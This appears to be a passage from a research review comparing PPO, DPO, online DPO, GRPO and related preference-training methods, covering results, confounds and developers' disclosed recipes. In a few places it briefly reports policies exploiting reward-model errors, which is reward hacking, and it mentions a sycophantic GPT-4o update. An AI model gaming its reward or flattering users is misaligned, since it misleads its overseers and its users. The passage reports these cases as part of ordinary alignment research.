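Normalising advantages is the same whitening that other PPO projects use. To make the reference policy move, the program keeps updating its weights as a moving average weighted towards past values. The reference then slowly follows the trained policy, so the KL penalty restrains recent drift more than total drift. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a fixed reference could hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. With a moving reference, their final version of PPO no longer optimises exactly the objective from which DPO starts.

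On code, the model trained with basic PPO did worse than the SFT model, so a test of basic PPO alone would have suggested that PPO does not work. On dialogue, basic PPO scored 0.706, far above DPO's 0.611, and the three changes together added only 0.012. Poor tuning can therefore explain weak PPO results on code, but not why PPO beat DPO on dialogue in this paper and lost to it on summaries a year earlier.

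### Holding the data fixed (2024)

Comparing published models mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. The Tülu 2.5 project at the Allen Institute for AI separated the two by starting from a strong open SFT model and changing one part of training at a time. The team compared 14 preference datasets and found that the most useful were varied, machine-generated and labelled separately for different aspects of quality. Correctly labelling the better answer in each pair mattered more than the quality of the answers themselves.

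Interconnects, a newsletter by a member of the team, reports that switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised the overall score by 1.2 points. The team then tried two common suggestions for improving PPO further. Training a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised some benchmark scores but not others, and adding more reasoning prompts did not reliably help either. The 1.2-point advantage is small, but the comparison was better controlled than those in other papers that found larger gaps.

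*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found negligible changes in toxic language after PPO or DPO, often within the margin of error. The tests covered harmless and toxic user prompts, with ordinary and adversarial standing instructions. Xu and colleagues reported much larger safety gains, but they used training data with explicit safety labels and scored the answers with models from the same project as that data.

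### Broader searches and newer models (2025 and 2026)

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) addressed unequal tuning by giving 17 algorithms the same computing budget. For each algorithm, they tested 27 combinations per task, using three values for each of three settings. They did over 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, on forum summaries and HH-RLHF. DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, and imitation of the best of several answers performed best, and PPO was not in this leading group.

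Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, so their result compares ways of updating a policy from fresh feedback and provides little evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset. They suggest that PPO constrains the policy too much by combining limits on each update with a KL penalty.

The judge also limits what their ranking can show. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared answers to 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues estimated that its judgments were right 70% of the time. With such a judge, a policy with a true win rate of 60% would have a measured win rate of 54% on average. The random error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

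In 2026, Li compared DPO with a version of GRPO on school mathematics but left PPO out of the main comparison. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO solved 58.0% of the problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. GRPO did not keep this advantage on MATH, a set of harder competition questions, where it came fourth of five methods and only 0.54 points separated the best from the worst. Li attributes most of the gap on school mathematics to how well each model learned the required answer format.

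*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) included both PPO and DPO, and scored models on eight kinds of task, such as reasoning, coding and writing. PPO's average was 0.24 points higher than DPO's on SmolLM-3B, while DPO's was 0.22 higher on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.02 higher on a third model. But neither method changed any model's average by more than 0.14 points from its starting value, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

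### Rising accuracy and falling win rates (2026)

He and colleagues returned to HH-RLHF with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-5.2 as the judge. Their main experiment tracked DPO and a reward-model method, GRPO rather than PPO, as each policy moved away from the reference policy.

DPO's accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept rising as the KL divergence grew, but its win rate against the SFT model peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At low divergences, before its decline, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence.

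Accuracy on held-out pairs can mislead, possibly because the implicit reward gets worse at ranking the policy's own answers during training. While training with Ultra-DPO, their extension of DPO, He and colleagues used the implicit reward to rank pairs of the policy's current answers. Its rankings matched GPT-5.2's on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through training, but on only 54.6% by the end.

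GRPO's reward model may still have had exploitable errors, even though GRPO improved steadily. When He and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty more widely, policies trained online with a reward model eventually ranked held-out human preference pairs worse than chance. They see this as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model, though the evidence is indirect.

The same paper also compares DPO directly with PPO, and which did better depended on the test. On HH-RLHF, DPO beat the SFT model 84.3 ± 0.5% of the time, while PPO beat it 80.9 ± 3.0% of the time. The variation across PPO's three runs was almost as large as the gap between the methods. PPO's answers scored higher on a separate reward model, averaging 7.8 against 6.6 for DPO's. When the team trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 preference pairs, PPO had the higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat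 benchmark, at 72.5% against 69.1% for DPO. He and colleagues conclude that neither family of methods had a consistent advantage.

Another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset as a check. DPO won 65.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, RLOO won 63.2% and GRPO won 62.6%. The check did not include PPO.

### The results side by side

The next table lists the direct comparisons between PPO and DPO on a fixed dataset. Percentages are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and judges differ from row to row.

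| Study | Policy | Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-J, 6 billion | Forum summaries, wins against human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| | | News summaries, wins against human-written ones | 36% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Dialogue, wins against each other | 30% | 42% |
| | | Safe answers | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| | Code Llama, 34 billion | CodeContests problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% |
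| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, 2026 | SmolLM, 3 billion | Average over eight kinds of task | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | The same | 6.45 | 6.23 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Dialogue, wins against the SFT model | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| | | AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against the SFT model | 69.1% | 72.5% |

The only very large difference between PPO and DPO was in competitive programming, where PPO learned from test results rather than a reward model. On dialogue, Xu et al. and He et al. got opposite results using the same dataset.

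### Why the results are hard to compare

Unequal tuning is one possible reason for that disagreement. Xu and colleagues improved PPO step by step and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. For DPO they searched over batch sizes but used a single learning rate. They also varied β, which affected PPO more. PPO led DPO on dialogue by 0.107 points at β = 0.1, but by only 0.032 at β = 0.2. He and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO and 15 for PPO. Even an equal number of trials would have favoured DPO, since PPO has many more settings that can be chosen badly.

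The methods also used different amounts of data and computation. In the 2023 summary experiment, PPO trained on extra prompts that had no human labels. In the 2024 experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO made five passes through the dialogue prompts and DPO made two. On the programming problems, PPO made sixteen passes and DPO made one, though DPO was stopped early because it was already getting worse. In He and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO took 18.7 GPU-hours, GRPO took 30.6 and PPO took 58.1, including 12.5 for the reward model. The computation used for one PPO policy could have trained three DPO policies. Training one DPO policy for three times as long on the same pairs would probably not have helped, because its win rate had already peaked.

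AI judges gave most of the verdicts. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, people agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons between PPO and DPO. The judges' bias towards longer responses is a particular concern, and correcting for it may not be enough. According to Interconnects, the Tülu 2.5 models trained with PPO scored highly on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". In He and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, PPO still led DPO after the length correction, but that lead could still reflect other biases in the judge.

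Finally, the models were small. The largest policy in any of these experiments had 34 billion parameters and was trained only on code. In the chat and summary experiments, no policy had more than 13 billion parameters. Rankings can change with size even within this range, as they did for SimPO in Li's tests and for PPO on APPS.

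## Online DPO, combined pipelines and what developers use

PPO and DPO differ in the source of the answers, the judge and the loss. A direct comparison can't show which difference matters, but other methods change fewer of these at a time.

| Method | Source of the answers | Judge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A fixed dataset | Usually people | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | The policy at the start of each round | People, a reward model or an AI judge | DPO |
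| Online DPO | The current policy | A reward model or an AI judge | DPO |
| PPO, RLOO and GRPO | The current policy | A reward model or an automatic check | Policy gradient |

Online DPO and RLOO can share a reward model and sampling method, so comparing them mostly tests the effect of the loss. Comparing online DPO with ordinary DPO tests the effect of the data, because both use the same loss.

### Online DPO step by step

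Online DPO adds sampling and judging to the usual training loop.

```
start the policy from the reference policy

for each batch of prompts x:
    sample two answers to each prompt from the current policy
    have the judge choose between them
    y_w ← the chosen answer;  y_l ← the other
    step the policy to reduce the DPO loss on (x, y_w, y_l)
```

After the policy writes the two answers, the program treats them as fixed text, so ordinary backpropagation still works. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which a language model judges the answers, because asking people at every step would cost too much.

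Fresh answers let training correct mistakes that a fixed dataset doesn't cover. Suppose labellers compared only A with B, and DPO produced a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.052, 0.048 and 0.90. More comparisons of A and B will not reduce C's probability. In online DPO, 18% of sampled pairs set C against one of the other two answers, and a competent judge rejects C every time. At β = 1, a pair in which A beats C has a weight of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, so C's probability falls quickly. But another 81% of the pairs contain C twice and don't change the policy.

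Online DPO loses most of DPO's simplicity. With 7-billion-parameter networks, it needs about 140 GB of memory for the policy, the reference policy and the reward model, the same as RLOO. It also has to generate text throughout training, and the policy can again exploit the judge's errors.

He and colleagues argue that online DPO has the same objective as the two-stage method once its samples cover every answer the policy gives. Their argument is about which answers enter the objective, but the labels also matter. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, A beats B every time instead of 73% of the time, and the DPO loss keeps widening the gap between them beyond the one in π*. A judge that chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities would avoid this.

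### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO samples less often. The policy answers a large set of prompts, a judge labels the answers, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. The pauses between rounds leave time to collect human labels.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the reference policy fixed or replace it with the latest policy each round. If they replace it, the penalty applies only to drift within each round. In the three-answer example, one exact round at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. A second round from that new reference gives 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, the same as the best policy for a single round from the original reference at β = 0.5. In general, k exact rounds with a moving reference give the same result as one round with β divided by k.

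*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested training schedules between offline and fully online, on tasks with and without automatically checkable answers. Fully online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well and clearly beat offline DPO. A semi-online version, which updated the sampling model less often, performed almost as well as the fully online one. This suggests that the source of the training answers matters more than the choice of loss, and that the answers can come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

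### Why fresh answers might help

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the gap by training with the same loss online and offline. They used IPO because PPO's loss depends on fresh samples and has no obvious offline version. They relabelled four public preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model in place of human raters. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. The online policies used less accurate labels from a smaller preference model trained on the same data.

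The online policies still had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and higher peak win rates on all four datasets. Better tuning can't explain this, because the team searched over settings for the offline runs but used one fixed configuration for the online runs.

The team then tested whether online training performs better because it covers more answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. The shuffled pairs gave hardly better results than the ordinary dataset, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO.

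Better answers did not close the gap with online training either. When both answers in every pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts. A large difference in quality between the two answers was not enough if the policy was unlikely to write either of them.

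A third possibility was that the online policies were trained with a more accurate judge. That judge, a separate preference model, did rank answers better than the offline policies did. But among offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to how good their answers were. The online policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better answers than the offline policies.

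The last two tests changed the loss and the model size. With a loss that imitates the winning answer, the gap remained on most datasets, but this time training on shuffled online data closed it. Coverage may therefore explain the gap for imitation but not for IPO. Increasing the policy size to as much as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

These tests are evidence against each explanation on its own, but not against a combination of them. The set-up may also make online training look better than it is, because the preference model and the golden model were both T5 models, and a small T5 model may predict a large one's preferences more easily than people's.

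### When the best answers are rare

The benefit of fresh answers also depends on how often the reference policy already gives good ones. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) created tasks in which the reward depended only on length. In one, shorter was always better, so the reference policy seldom gave the best answers. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference policy already favoured.

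They varied how stale PPO's samples became by drawing 64 to 256 answers at a time and training on 64 per step. When short answers were best, fresher samples gave faster progress and better policies, especially when they also skewed the preference data towards short answers and away from what the reference policy wrote. When answers of average length were best, freshness made almost no difference.

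Tajwar and colleagues then ran an online form of DPO. They sampled several answers from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and built preference pairs from the ranking. On the two tasks that rewarded short answers, online DPO learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and reached better results. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

Tajwar and colleagues' explanation is that sampling finds answers the dataset lacks, while a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers quickly shifts probability among the answers found so far. They do not claim that online DPO will always beat PPO, and a reward for brevity is far simpler than human preference.

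### When a policy's own answers are the wrong data

A weak policy may learn little from comparing two of its own bad answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with two rounds of DPO, using either the policy's own answers or existing answers from UltraFeedback. The same AI judge labelled both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 before and after one round. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's.

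| Starting model | Before | After training on dataset answers | After training on own answers | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on dataset answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on its own answers | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |
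| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

Zephyr did best when trained first on the dataset and then on its own answers. Sun and colleagues describe two stages. A weak policy first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and a stronger one needs high-quality answers to improve further. They propose using the last column to decide which data to train on, with developers using the dataset while its answers usually win and the policy's own answers after that. This test picked the better data in every row except the fourth.

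A further experiment supports the idea of stages but raises a problem for the test. Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, these answers raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. In the second round, they added 8.6 points and the dataset added 3.0. Variety seems to matter early on, but the test measures only quality. Following the test would probably have meant choosing Llama 3's answers in the first round, when they worked no better than Zephyr's own.

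These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, whose SFT model had already learned to imitate both answers in every pair. Their policies started out producing answers similar to those in the dataset, so training on it could improve them less than it could improve Zephyr.

### Human labels and fresh answers together

If human labels are reliable but cover few answers, and fresh answers have broad coverage but uncertain labels, a developer might use both. He and colleagues do this with Ultra-DPO, which adds a second term to DPO's objective:

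J_Ultra = J_DPO + λ × average of [r̂(x,y) − β₂ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] over new answers

J_DPO is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The implicit reward r̂ = β₁ log(π/π_ref) replaces a reward model, and the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. At each step, the policy trains on human preference pairs and generates two new answers per prompt. Training reinforces the new answer with the higher implicit reward, and λ = 0.03 keeps this second signal weak.

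The gradient of the extra term is

λ(β₁ − β₂) × average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)

This average is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy. He et al. found that β₁ should be larger than β₂, which makes the extra term reward the policy for moving further from the reference policy. This term contains no new judgement of quality and only amplifies the changes DPO has already made.

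In the three-answer example, suppose DPO has reached probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C. Before multiplying by λ(β₁ − β₂), the extra term raises A's logit by 0.33 and lowers the other two by 0.19 and 0.14, which is an improvement. If likelihood displacement had instead produced probabilities of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.85, the same term would raise the logit of the wrong answer, C, by 0.31.

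The method still did well. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's win rates against the SFT model after training on HH-RLHF for dialogue and on UltraFeedback for AlpacaEval.

| Method | Dialogue | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 78.4% |

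Online DPO did no better than DPO here, although it did better in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, so training on fresh answers does not always help. Ultra-DPO also beat every other method on dialogue with half the human labels. It took 27.9 GPU-hours, about 49% more than DPO but less than half as many as PPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a different dataset, it won 69.3% of comparisons, against 65.8% for DPO.

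Ultra-DPO is sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9% by the end of training. At 0.10, it ended at 2.2%. Runaway divergence like this would be expected when the reward for divergence is too strong.

HyPO, Song and colleagues' earlier extension of DPO, also uses new answers and improved on DPO, but it penalises divergence on those answers. The two results are compatible if the DPO policies had moved different distances from the reference policy. Song and colleagues' DPO policies had diverged from it by 45 and 69, whereas in one of He and colleagues' comparisons DPO had diverged by only 17 and Ultra-DPO by 47. The models and datasets differ, so this is only a possible explanation. Distance alone can't account for Ultra-DPO's gains, because DPO's win rate eventually fell when He and colleagues weakened its regularisation.

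### Which tasks suit which method

DPO needs prompts with answers attached, but PPO can learn from prompts alone if something can score what the policy writes. InstructGPT's PPO stage relied on such prompts, and a company with many user requests but few labels could do the same.

PPO and its relatives are also better suited to numerical rewards than DPO is. Suppose three programs pass ten, nine and zero of ten tests. PPO can use these scores directly, but DPO has to turn them into preference pairs, which treat a win of ten to nine the same as a win of ten to zero. Lambert lists variants that restore some of this information, such as REBEL, which adds the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers.

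Fresh sampling is especially attractive when a program can check the answers, because labelling them takes little effort. Online DPO can use such checks too, but it needs one sampled answer that passes and another that fails, so it has no pair to train on if every answer to a prompt fails.

Long, multi-step tasks are hardest for ordinary DPO. Two attempts to repair a program may diverge at the first command and have little in common after that, and a label on the whole attempt doesn't identify the step that went wrong. A value model can estimate progress at each step, which may be why PPO kept its advantage over GRPO longest on command-line tasks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* suggests semi-online DPO for such tasks, since the model can keep learning while slow attempts finish.

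DPO is the natural choice for a team with a fixed set of human comparisons and little computing power. PPO can use the same comparisons, but only by training a reward model on them and using it to score new samples. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on AI-labelled pairs. He thinks changing the data usually matters more than changing the loss.

### What developers have disclosed

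Recent open recipes combine these methods. Lambert, lead author of the Tülu 3 paper, describes that recipe's three stages: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers on about 10,000 prompts. The preference stage made the model much better at chat and improved other skills. The reinforcement learning stage used only mathematics prompts, and the model kept its general abilities. Developers have applied the recipe to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models.

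Tülu 3's preference data included answers from the policy (the model in training) alongside answers from other models. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams independently chose to use only other models' answers, taking the preferred ones from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the difference between the two answers matters more than their source. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that a large difference doesn't help when both answers are far from the policy. They used much smaller models and an earlier generation of data, so their result may not carry over.

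Developers use reinforcement learning more heavily to train reasoning models. DeepSeek first trained R1 on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning examples, then ran a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used the resulting model to build about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences, so human preferences were used mainly at the end of training.

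The newest disclosed recipes often end with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate specialist models, in areas such as coding or mathematics, using SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. They then train a single student model on answers it generates itself, using feedback from the specialists. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model whose technical report described the modern form of this process. Several others have followed.

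| Model | Disclosed final stages |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Two consecutive rounds of distillation, from more than ten specialists |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Distillation from nine specialists |
| DeepSeek V4 | Distillation from more than ten specialists |
| GLM-5 | Three stages of reinforcement learning, then distillation |

These recipes sample fresh responses during training, as PPO does, but replace its single reward model with several teachers. Lambert says DPO remains widely used because it is simple and lets teams test data changes quickly. He expects the rise of reasoning models to bring more investment in reinforcement learning for preference training, which should make its infrastructure more robust in the long term.

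The developers of the most capable models disclose much less. Lambert writes that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the full details. OpenAI did not name the algorithm even in its account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Outsiders therefore can't establish how much of these models' preference training uses PPO, DPO or something else.
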